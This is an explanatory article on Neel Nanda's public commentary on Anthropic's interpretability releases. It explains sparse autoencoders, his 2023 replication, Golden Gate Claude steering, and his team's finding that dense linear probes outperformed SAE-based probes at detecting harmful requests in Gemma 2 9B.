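# Neel Nanda's public commentary on Anthropic's interpretability releases

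## Who Nanda is and the methods he was judging

Neel Nanda is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. He leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and previously worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Since 2023 he has commented publicly on three Anthropic releases. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), used a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract readable concepts from a very small language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) did the same for a commercial Claude model and was accompanied by Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration version that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The circuit tracing papers of 2025 mapped how such concepts influence one another as a model produces an answer.

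### A former colleague and a competitor

In 2025 Nanda described his route into interpretability to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast. After a mathematics degree, he took a gap year instead of a quantitative finance job he had been offered, and did three AI safety internships, none of which he much enjoyed. Then Chris Olah, whom Nanda calls the field's de facto founder, offered him a job at Anthropic, where he was roughly the fourth person on the interpretability team. He later worked as an independent researcher, and was about to move to DeepMind when AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI risk, interviewed him. He joined DeepMind as an individual researcher and became team lead a few months later, when the previous lead stepped down.

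When Robert Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, Nanda was 26 and led a team of about eight. He had also supervised about 50 junior researchers, mainly through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established mentors. Much of the work credited to Nanda is therefore work he supervised. He says the MATS scholar who led one well-known paper did basically all of the work on it.

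When Nanda assesses an Anthropic paper, he is judging the work of a former employer that now competes with his current one, and for much of this period his team was building the same kind of tool. This gives him some reason to criticize Anthropic's work too harshly. But his team had put a lot of work into SAEs, so he also had reason to hope that Anthropic's SAEs worked. His relations with the people there look friendly too. Bricken and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback, and in 2025 he was still recommending Anthropic to job-seekers.

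### Where he comments

His first assessment is a signed comment summarising his own replication, published at the end of *Towards Monosemanticity* alongside invited comments from other outside researchers. His view of the field in mid-2024 is in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, which he labels as personal "hot takes" rather than the opinions of his team or employer. He also admits that he "shamelessly" recommends his own papers there. The rest of his commentary is in threads on X, forum posts and long interviews. Some of the forum posts are joint statements. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which he signed in December 2025 with Lewis Smith and six other colleagues, explains the team's turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It is weaker evidence of Nanda's own views than a post he wrote alone.

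Nanda told 80,000 Hours that 95% of people never read past the first post of a thread, so anything the author cares about has to be in it. The figure is his rule of thumb, not a measurement. He considers it "intellectually dishonest" to open a thread with hype and put all the caveats in the second post, because the author knows most readers will never reach them. He also tries to post about any interpretability paper he thinks is good, so his threads probably lean towards praise, and his silence about a paper could mean several things.

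His guide for researchers, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), applies the same idea to papers. Readers rarely take away more than a few sentences, so he advises researchers to choose those sentences carefully. He also wants them to state their work's limitations, and he especially insists on baselines, the simpler or established methods against which researchers compare a new one. Decent results support only the claim that a method works at all. To show that it is worth using, researchers have to beat the best alternative, after putting real effort into making that alternative strong. Much of his later criticism of SAEs relies on this distinction.

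### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers, one after another, then revise these lists until the model can predict the next token. The lists it computes along the way are its activations. Researchers who have the model can read every activation, but as Nanda puts it, "We just don't know what any of it means."

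A typical layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies the token's list by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, which "fires" when its value is above zero.

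Olah's early work on image models, which drew Nanda to interpretability, found neurons that detected curves and one that responded to all kinds of pictures connected with Donald Trump. These findings encouraged the natural hope that each neuron stands for one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

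One explanation is that researchers were looking along the wrong axes. Nanda asks listeners to picture activations with only two numbers, so that each is a point on a flat map. If the meaningful directions are the two diagonals, "up" and "right" are each a blend of both and look disordered, but the structure becomes clear when the map is rotated. A direction that corresponds to one concept is called a feature, and how far the activation extends along it gives the concept's strength. Nanda contributed evidence for this picture by reanalysing a network that plays the board game Othello. Li and colleagues had studied the network and seemed to find information that was not stored as directions, but Nanda found an interpretation in which it was.

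Rotation alone can't be enough, though, if there are more concepts than numbers. Nanda gives the example of a model with 10,000 numbers in its activations and millions of concepts. Only 10,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular in such a space, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features in a layer than it has dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another a little. This tradeoff works because concepts are sparse. Almost every concept is irrelevant to almost every sentence, so two overlapping features are seldom active together. A single neuron then takes part in many features, so a researcher learns little from reading it alone.

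Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to show that a neuron can become unreadable even without superposition. In their example, one neuron either fires or doesn't, and four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that mixes the two situations.

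Nanda's own projects at least partly supported the superposition account. One MATS paper he supervised found some neurons with a single clear meaning, such as "this text is in French", but also that the model detects compound terms like "social security" through many polysemantic neurons at once. His team also tried to work out how MLP layers store facts and found many more facts than neurons, but the project failed at its main aim, as he says in the annotated list.

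The account is now in dispute. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence. He blames the muddle in Inception v1 on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. He reports that after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, also from the start-up Goodfire, finds that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Nanda disputes Cammarata's conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). If neurons are readable as they stand, researchers have much less need for a second network, such as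 an SAE, to untangle them.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes in an activation, describes it as a short list of active features, and rebuilds the activation from that list. Let x be an activation with n numbers, and let the SAE have a dictionary of m features, with m usually much larger than n. The encoder, the decoder and the loss that training tries to minimise are:

```
f  = ReLU(W_enc x + b)
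x' = W_dec f + c
loss = ||x − x'||² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + ... + f_m)
```

The encoder's output f holds one strength per feature, and ReLU sets many of these to exactly zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder adds up the active directions, weighted by their strengths, and then adds a fixed offset c. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for a shorter description. Bricken and colleagues subtract c from x before encoding, which is equivalent to using a different b. They also hold every column of W_dec to length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate.

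An example with invented numbers shows what the penalty does. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the model uses three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The SAE has already learned these directions, c is zero, and the activation is x = (3, 4). There are two numbers to match and three strengths to choose, so many descriptions rebuild x perfectly:

| Strength of d₁ | Strength of d₂ | Strength of d₃ | Rebuilt x | Squared error | Sum of f | Loss with λ = 0.1 |
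|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

Reconstruction error can't choose between these rows. The penalty can, and it picks the description with one active feature. (It would also shave that feature's strength slightly, to 4.95, since a tiny error costs less than the penalty it saves.)

This choice is right only if features rarely occur together. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are both present at strength 5, so that x = (5, 5). The true description has a sum of 10, but 1.25 of d₁ plus 6.25 of d₃ also gives (5, 5) with a sum of only 7.5. The loss is therefore lower for a description that includes a feature that wasn't there. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and much more room, but the method still requires that only a few features be active at a time.

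The encoder also has to find the description in a single pass. In the example, an encoder with rows (1, −3/4), (−4/3, 1) and (2.5, 2.5), and biases 0, 0 and −12.5, turns (3, 4) into the correct strengths of 0, 0 and 5. The first two rows are tilted away from d₃ so that their outputs stay at zero when only d₃ is present. Bricken and colleagues saw similar tilting in the SAEs they trained, which is why they let the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's.

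More powerful methods than the SAE exist for this kind of problem. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as powerful as one.

The loss has no term for meaning. Nanda stresses this in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he calls the step from "interpretable" to "sparse" an important and weird logical leap. Researchers wanted concepts that people can understand, but nobody knows how to write that goal as a formula. They could write one for sparsity, so they optimised that and then checked whether the results made sense, which they often but not always did.

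### Steering and linear probes

Steering means changing a model's behaviour while it runs, either by adding a direction to its activations or by fixing a feature at a chosen strength. Golden Gate Claude is a famous example. The direction can come from an SAE, but researchers can also get one with less compute by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set.

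A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one chosen concept in activations. A researcher collects and labels examples with and without the concept, then fits weights so that the weighted sum of the activation's numbers is high for the first group and low for the second. Probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability and take very little compute to run.

The probe therefore needs labels, and someone has to decide in advance what to look for. An SAE needs only a large supply of activations, and it may find a concept that nobody had thought of. But its features have no names, so after training a person or another model has to read the texts on which each feature fires and guess what they have in common, and the guess can be wrong. Nanda adds that the direction an SAE learns for a concept often differs slightly from the one a researcher would find by looking for that concept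 deliberately.

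## Towards Monosemanticity (2023): praise and a replication

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer language model. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they examined one with 4,096 features in the most detail. Experiments on a model this small take little compute, and researchers can calculate almost directly how each feature changes the model's next-token prediction. The model is also very weak, so it was unclear whether the results would carry over to useful models.

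### What Anthropic found

Several features respond to Base64, a way of writing computer data such as images as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary had one such feature, which seemed to fire on every Base64 token. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit feature gave less weight to a digit as the next token, which makes sense because the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, would normally have merged two adjacent digits into one.

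The third feature had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the Base64 strings on which it fired most and found ordinary text. With 16,384 features in total, many more responded to Base64, a pattern the researchers call feature splitting. Nanda later called the several Base64 features unexpected, and hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe for "Base64 that encodes plain text".

Bricken and colleagues admit that they picked their most detailed examples for being easy to analyse, so they also tested typical features. One author scored samples without knowing whether they came from features or neurons. On a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0 and the median feature sample scored 12. In an automated test, Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to guess which tokens the unit made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for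 neurons, where chance was 50%.

To check whether the features just reflected patterns in the training text, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the scrambled model. Many of that SAE's features fired on a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. They also trained a second model from a different random start and found similar features in it.

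Nanda called Towards Monosemanticity "awesome" when it came out. In a later review, posted under Bricken and colleagues' forum announcement of the paper, he credited it with much of the field's turn to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), including his own. He thought SAEs were "highly imperfect" but the best current bet for finding out which concepts a model represents, and he expected whatever eventually worked to resemble them at least vaguely. He also mentioned "various complaints and caveats" about the paper but didn't list them there.

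### The replication

Nanda gives the full account of his replication in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He used gelu-1l, an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on 2 billion tokens. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU. His first few attempts failed because he had set the sparsity penalty too high, and almost all the features stopped firing. He released two trained SAEs with a tutorial and some "(very!) rough" training code.

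| | Bricken and colleagues, main SAE | Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 512 | 2,048 |
| Features | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Training data for the SAE | 8 billion activations | 2 billion tokens |
| Share of the layer's contribution kept | 79% | 92% |
| Features that never fired | 4% | none |
| Very rare features | 7% (under 1 token in 1,000,000) | about 60% (under 1 token in 10,000) |

The "share kept" row measures how much the layer still helps the model's predictions after a researcher replaces its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's average prediction loss is 3.00 normally and 4.00 with every neuron in the layer set to zero. The layer's contribution is then 1.00. If the loss is 3.08 with the SAE's reconstruction in place, the share kept is:

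```
(4.00 − 3.08) / (4.00 − 3.00) = 0.92
```

Nanda also tried mean ablation, which replaces the activations with their average over many texts. This scored 25% (a loss of 3.75 in the example), even though the average contains no information about the specific text. The SAE recovered about 89% of the remaining 75%.

His 92% doesn't show that his SAE was better than Anthropic's, because the two models differ and anyone can raise the score by adding features or weakening the sparsity penalty. Anthropic's largest dictionary reached 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn that the last few per cent may take far more features to explain.

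Nanda checked the first eight features that weren't extremely rare, and six seemed interpretable. One fired on headlines and text in title case. Another fired on phrases like "and I" and made "'ll" more likely to come next. He says he didn't study this rigorously, and with only eight features, the true share of interpretable ones could be anywhere from about a third to nearly all. The sample also leaves out the rare features, which were more than half of the dictionary and which he couldn't interpret. Still, he got the main result with a different model and his own code, which is decent evidence that it didn't depend on something peculiar to Anthropic's setup.

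### Features that use many neurons

Nanda then asked how many neurons each feature involves. A feature's decoder direction has one weight per neuron, so he squared the weights and checked how much of the total came from the largest few. About 4% of the ordinary features depended mainly on one neuron and another 4% on roughly two to ten. The other 92% were dense, with their top ten neurons accounting for less than 35% of the total.

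He found this "pretty surprising". He could understand a neuron that detects French as something that adds up evidence and fires past a threshold, and he could perhaps extend that picture to a handful of neurons working together. For a feature that involves hundreds of neurons he had "no idea how to reason" about what the layer was computing. The SAE can show that such a feature is present without explaining how the layer produced it. (Transcoders were a later attempt to get around this problem.)

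The individual neurons still mattered somewhat. Nanda measured the kurtosis of each feature's weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest, and found that it was higher than for random directions in almost every feature. He also couldn't rule out that the real features involve few neurons and the SAE had learned noisy versions of them.

### Detecting a feature and representing it

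Nanda agreed with Bricken and colleagues' decision to let each feature's encoder and decoder directions differ. Cunningham and colleagues, who were working on SAEs at the same time, had forced the two to be equal. In Nanda's account, the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the activation when present. The encoder detects the feature, so its direction should be the one that best measures the feature's strength without interference from overlapping features.

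That is why the encoder in the earlier two-dimensional example had tilted rows. With only d₃ present, the activation was (3, 4), so an encoder that used d₁ itself, (1, 0), to detect d₁ would have wrongly output 3. The rows wouldn't need to tilt if all the features were perpendicular, but in superposition they can't all be.

Nanda checked this on his trained SAE using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was 0.5. Training could have made the two directions equal but didn't, which supports keeping them separate.

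### The rare features

The strangest result was that the 60% of features that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 had nearly identical encoder directions. Of these directions, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of the features in the group fired together. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely. Removing the whole group only lowered the share kept from 92% to 91%.

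The contrast with Anthropic's 7% is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counted only features that fired on less than one token in a million. By the end of Nanda's training, most of his rare features fired between 3 and 10 times per 100,000 tokens, so they wouldn't have counted. He suspected that his method for reviving unused features also contributed to the difference. He gave them new random weights, whereas Anthropic pointed them at inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

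Nanda trained a second SAE from a different random seed, and the same shared direction appeared, with a similarity of 0.96. He took this to suggest that it was "a true thing about the model" and not just an artifact of the SAE. In the paper's appendix, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues call their own cluster of rare features an apparent artifact of training. Nanda tried and failed to work out what the direction meant. When he trained an SAE that was not allowed to use it, a new cluster formed around another direction.

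A commenter on his post proposed that these were dying features. A feature's weights change only when it fires, so a useless feature dies more slowly as it gets rarer, and training may stop before it is completely dead. The commenter also explained the shared direction. There may be one best boundary for keeping a feature off on almost all activations, and every dying feature would drift towards it. Nothing similar pulls the decoder directions together. If a researcher forbids the best boundary, the features can gather at another that is nearly as good.

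Nanda found this "pretty persuasive". He added that when he trained SAEs on a two-layer model with the same settings, he got truly dead features and few extremely rare ones. That fits the explanation, though he had also switched to a different part of the layer, which might account for the difference. The commenter expected the features to keep getting rarer, but in Nanda's original run they became more common late in training. That fits the explanation less well, though his repeated resets make the trend hard to interpret.

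Four months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Templeton, Batson and Henighan proposed an explanation for the direction Nanda had found. Some of the model's neurons are weakly active on all text. The SAE subtracts a fixed offset before encoding, which leaves each of these neurons with roughly the same non-zero value on every token. The encoder can use this constant to keep a feature switched off. If the value is −0.2, for instance, a weight of 3 lowers the feature's input by 0.6 on every token. Training pushes useless features to fire less, so their encoder weights all become concentrated on these neurons.

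If this is right, Nanda and Anthropic were each partly correct. The direction recurs across seeds because the weakly active neurons are part of the model, but the features result from failed training. Anthropic says the sparsity penalty kills them before they come to represent anything useful.

Features can also die for reasons other than the penalty. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that with identical settings almost no features died on the language model GPT-2, while over 70% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They trace the difference to activation dimensions whose average is large compared with how much they vary between tokens. So the model under study may also account for some of the gap between Nanda's counts and Anthropic's.

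### A bug and a better target

Nanda disclosed a mistake in his training code. He meant to keep every decoder direction at length one, and he removed the part of each update that pointed along the direction, but he didn't reset the length after each step. The reset was needed because even a perpendicular step makes a vector slightly longer. For example, a step of 0.1 from a vector of length 1 gives a length of about 1.005. He warned that the mistake might have affected his other results. His cosine similarities and neuron shares don't depend on length, so the bug could have changed them only by altering what the SAE learned.

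He also thought of an improvement too late to use it. A matrix turns the layer's 2,048 neuron values into 512 numbers, and the rest of the model receives only those, so three quarters of the dimensions in the neuron activations can't affect the output. For example, if the matrix just adds two neurons' values together, activations of (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same effect, but an SAE trained on the neurons has to use capacity to distinguish them.

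Nanda suggested training on the layer's output instead, which would make the SAE four times smaller. He guessed that the features would be much the same. The argument also applies to Anthropic's model, where the layer has 512 neurons and its output has 128 dimensions.

### The one-layer criticism

In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024), Nanda called *Towards Monosemanticity* foundational and recommended reading it in full. His main criticism was that Anthropic had studied only one-layer models. In such a model, only one step follows the MLP layer. That step turns activations into a score for each possible next token and is almost entirely linear, so doubling a feature's strength roughly doubles what it adds to each token's score. For example, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing directly raises the scores of words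 like "denominator". So it is not very surprising that the features turned out to be directions. In a deeper model, later layers process the activations further and could in principle use information stored in some other form.

Bricken and colleagues had themselves written that the linear structure might make their results less likely to generalize. They were somewhat reassured that other researchers had already found interpretable features in models with several layers.

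By 2024 Nanda thought later work had shown that the results "hold up". His examples included SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small's attention layers in a project he supervised, on Gemma-7B by his own team, and on Claude 3 Sonnet by Anthropic. OpenAI had also trained SAEs on GPT-4. Nanda hadn't explored their features properly, but his impression was that they weren't very interpretable.

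## Scaling Monosemanticity and Golden Gate Claude (2024): from enthusiasm to tests

On 21 May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which tested whether SAEs would work on a useful model. The team trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model that Anthropic's customers were using at the time. They used activations from the middle of the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training took less compute, and they chose the middle because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

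### Millions of features

| Features in the dictionary | Share that never fired in 10 million tokens | Working features left | Concept frequency at which the SAE has even odds of including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | slightly below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

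The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The last column comes from a result that Nanda "really loved". Anthropic's researchers compared how often a concept appeared in the training data with whether each SAE had a feature for it. The chance of finding a feature rises along an S-shaped curve as concepts get more common. It passes 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working features, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024). If the same rule held for larger SAEs, an SAE would need nearly a billion working features to have a 50% chance of including a concept that appears once in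 a billion tokens, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a complete list of a model's concepts.

Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though Anthropic trained the SAEs only on text. One fired both on code with security vulnerabilities and on abstract discussion of them. Nanda mentions an unsafe-code feature that fired on pictures of a warning that a web page may be insecure.

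The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model score about 1,000 of the feature's activations and found that the strong ones matched the interpretation very well. They say they chose this feature and three others because they were straightforward to interpret. They also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warn against reading much into these, since a model can have features that represent lying without itself lying.

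### Golden Gate Claude

To find out whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, researchers can steer with it. Suppose the feature has direction d and current strength f, and they want to fix it at s. They replace the activation x with

```
x_new = x + (s − f) d
```

and let the later layers continue from there. Anthropic's researchers set s well above the highest value the feature normally reaches. The bridge feature is at zero on nearly all text, so in practice they were adding the same vector, s times d, to almost every token.

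Sonnet then brought the bridge into most of its answers, and Anthropic put this version online for 24 hours. In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announcement, the model recommends spending $10 on the bridge toll and writes a love story about a car that can't wait to cross the bridge. Other features had subtler effects. Mowshowitz describes a code-error feature that made the model report a nonexistent error when turned up and ignore a real bug when turned down.

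A year after the demonstration, Nanda said, "I deeply love Golden Gate Claude." But in the days after the release, Mowshowitz paraphrased him as saying that people were too surprised by the result because they didn't know the prior work.

He gave a fuller verdict later in 2024, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. He thought the case studies were "very fun" and a good complement to OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, which had few case studies. In his view, the steering experiments showed that SAE features are real in the sense that they have abstract, causal effects on the model's computation. He didn't think they showed that SAEs are the best way to steer, because Anthropic hadn't compared them with ordinary steering vectors or prompting. He had met many people who concluded from Golden Gate Claude that they needed an SAE for steering,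 and he told them "you probably don't need to bother!"

The formula supports his view, because if fixing a feature mostly amounts to adding a constant vector, any method that finds a similar direction should have a similar effect. That includes subtracting averages, which takes less compute. But the SAE may still find a better direction. A month before Anthropic's release, Conmy and Nanda compared the two methods on an older model, GPT-2 XL, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*. A single SAE feature for anger steered clearly better than an existing anger vector. The results for weddings were mixed, and the SAE's reconstruction of the wedding vector steered slightly worse than the original.

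Anthropic stressed that Golden Gate Claude was neither a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) nor the result of extra training. That is accurate, but it leaves open whether a system prompt could have produced the same behaviour, a question Nanda raised with 80,000 Hours in July 2025. He first said that a prompt "probably couldn't have quite done it", because the model felt quite different. When the recording resumed five days later, he said only that maybe it could and maybe it couldn't. He also pointed out that the public saw only one successful demonstration, and couldn't tell whether a Claude obsessed with the Statue of Liberty or Australia was possible. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic's follow-up study of social biases, had already described the earlier steering experiments as qualitative.

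Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, was much harsher. On the day of the release, he accused Anthropic of repeatedly presenting cherry-picked examples instead of beating baselines on practical tasks, and said its interpretability work might be better explained by "safety washing". One commenter replied that learning whether the method scales to larger models was important in itself, and another added that outside researchers couldn't have run that experiment.

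### The case for downstream tasks

Nanda was already asking for such comparisons in 2024. He wrote in the annotated list that if SAEs were as useful as he and others believed, they should beat existing baselines "in a fair fight" on at least some real-world tasks.

He had come to distrust the usual alternative, measuring how closely an SAE approximates the model. In his 2023 replication, he had reported that the SAE kept 92% of the layer's contribution. In the 2025 interview he called a figure like 90% "kind of meaningless when you stare at it". Nobody knows whether detecting deception would take 90% or 99%, and an SAE with a worse score might capture deception better. He also doubted that there was one true set of concepts for an SAE to approximate. A downstream task avoids the problem because people outside interpretability can agree on what counts as success.

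Nanda accepts that new techniques often start out behind older ones that researchers have spent years improving, and he is happy for people to keep working on a method that performs worse, so long as they measure it honestly. But he expects a method that will be useful in two years to be doing something useful now. Some colleagues reply that SAEs might catch up with probes in a year and overtake them the year after. Nanda considers this unfalsifiable, though he grants it could be true.

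### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Nanda's team published its own comparison in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a forum post that lists him last among its eight authors. Smith, Rajamanoharan and Conmy wrote up the main experiment.

The task was to detect harmful requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Some harmful requests were disguised to get past the model's safeguards, and some harmless requests contained alarming text. The correct label depended only on what the user wanted, whether or not the model complied.

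The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and held back 1,014 similar ones for validation. They also tested the probes on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from different datasets and used disguises absent from the training data. This test mattered most because a detector that works only on familiar disguises would be of little use.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it can put weight on every number in the activation, so it can pick up many accidental patterns in the training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should have to rely on the concepts that matter most. The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

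The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Single SAE features did much worse and couldn't even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features classified the familiar examples almost perfectly but generalized less well than the dense probe, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. The post is inconsistent about the size of this gap, with "distinctly worse" in the summary but only a small remaining gap in the detailed results once a probe has five or more features.

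The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because they hadn't been trained on real chat conversations. Fine-tuning them on such conversations closed only about half the gap, though the best single feature then came close to the dense probe in some cases. Retraining SAEs from scratch on chat data did about as well as fine-tuning.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its score barely fell on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. A fall from 0.999 to about 0.95 means ranking roughly one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The probe could use any number of directions, so the SAE had probably discarded some of the relevant information.

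Nanda warned 80,000 Hours that the dense probe's near-perfect score would probably impress people more than it should. People who misuse models adapt to detection, and few of them have had a chance to attack a detector of this kind.

### What the SAEs did find

The SAEs helped clean the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could classify requests well using punctuation. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison.

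This also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts, so the results probably understate the value of SAEs slightly. But Smith and colleagues note that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems without an SAE, by looking at the texts that activated a linear probe most strongly.

The post offers several possible explanations for the sparse probes' failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate it. The SAE may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form or missed some of them. It may also have represented the accidental patterns as cleanly as the real ones, so that a sparse probe was no more likely to use the real ones. The team guessed that several of these were true. Nanda accepts that the SAE may have described the model faithfully and that the model may have had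 no single concept of harmful intent, but a probe that can piece the concept together is good enough for him.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is one known way an SAE can distort a concept. In Nanda's example, a model represents two facts about a word: that it starts with E, and that it is "elephant". Only the first should be active on "echo", while both should be active on "elephant", but the sparsity penalty discourages having both active at once.

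Suppose, with invented numbers, that "starts with E" is the direction (1, 0) and everything else about elephants is (0, 1). The activation on "elephant" is then (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction needs a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2 to rebuild it. If the elephant feature instead points along the diagonal, it can rebuild the activation alone with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training favours the diagonal feature. The "starts with E" feature then has to stay off for "elephant", and it ends up meaning "starts with E, except for elephant and perhaps ten other words".

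A researcher who relies on this feature to find words that start with E will miss the exceptions. In a less trivial example from Nanda, a large SAE may have separate features for Einstein, Feynman and many other scientists, each of which has absorbed the fact that the person is male. Someone who wants to know whether the model is representing a man then sees only "Einstein" and has to infer that the person is male. Researchers including some of Nanda's MATS scholars developed Matryoshka SAEs, which limit how sparse the SAE can become, and Nanda says these substantially reduce the problem.

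### A dispute about what failed

The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and that the field had probably over-invested in them, and it decided to move to other research for a while. It had similar doubts about related methods such as transcoders. The probing results were "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". The team also cited other groups' negative results on probing, removing knowledge from models, and steering. An Anthropic study of biology-related misuse did find a slight advantage for SAEs, but Smith and colleagues suspected that a better kind of probe would do as well.

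Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in an exchange on X that he copied beneath the post. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations into perfectly understandable concepts, with nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalize better. The experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that they would. He therefore thought the results showed the limits of interpretability in general rather than of SAEs. On this view, a linear probe used only as a classifier doesn't explain anything about the model, so when it performs best, the task didn't need interpretability.

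Nanda replied that his change of mind came from many failures together, and that his own team disagreed about how much this one should count. He would have been happy with SAEs that came close to the probes, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs hadn't captured the right concepts. Marks is right that the sparse probes are weak evidence about the quality of the SAEs, since the probes could have failed for other reasons. But his objection doesn't cover the probe on reconstructed activations, which wasn't sparse and still did worse, so that result does count against these particular SAEs.

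### Known and unknown concepts

By July 2025 Nanda considered SAEs a fairly useful tool that had received too much of the field's attention. He said he had made the March announcement slightly provocative to encourage a shift, and that people had often misread it as a claim that SAEs don't work. Part of his complaint was that SAEs required so many computing resources. His team's open SAEs for Gemma 2 took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much compute as training GPT-3.

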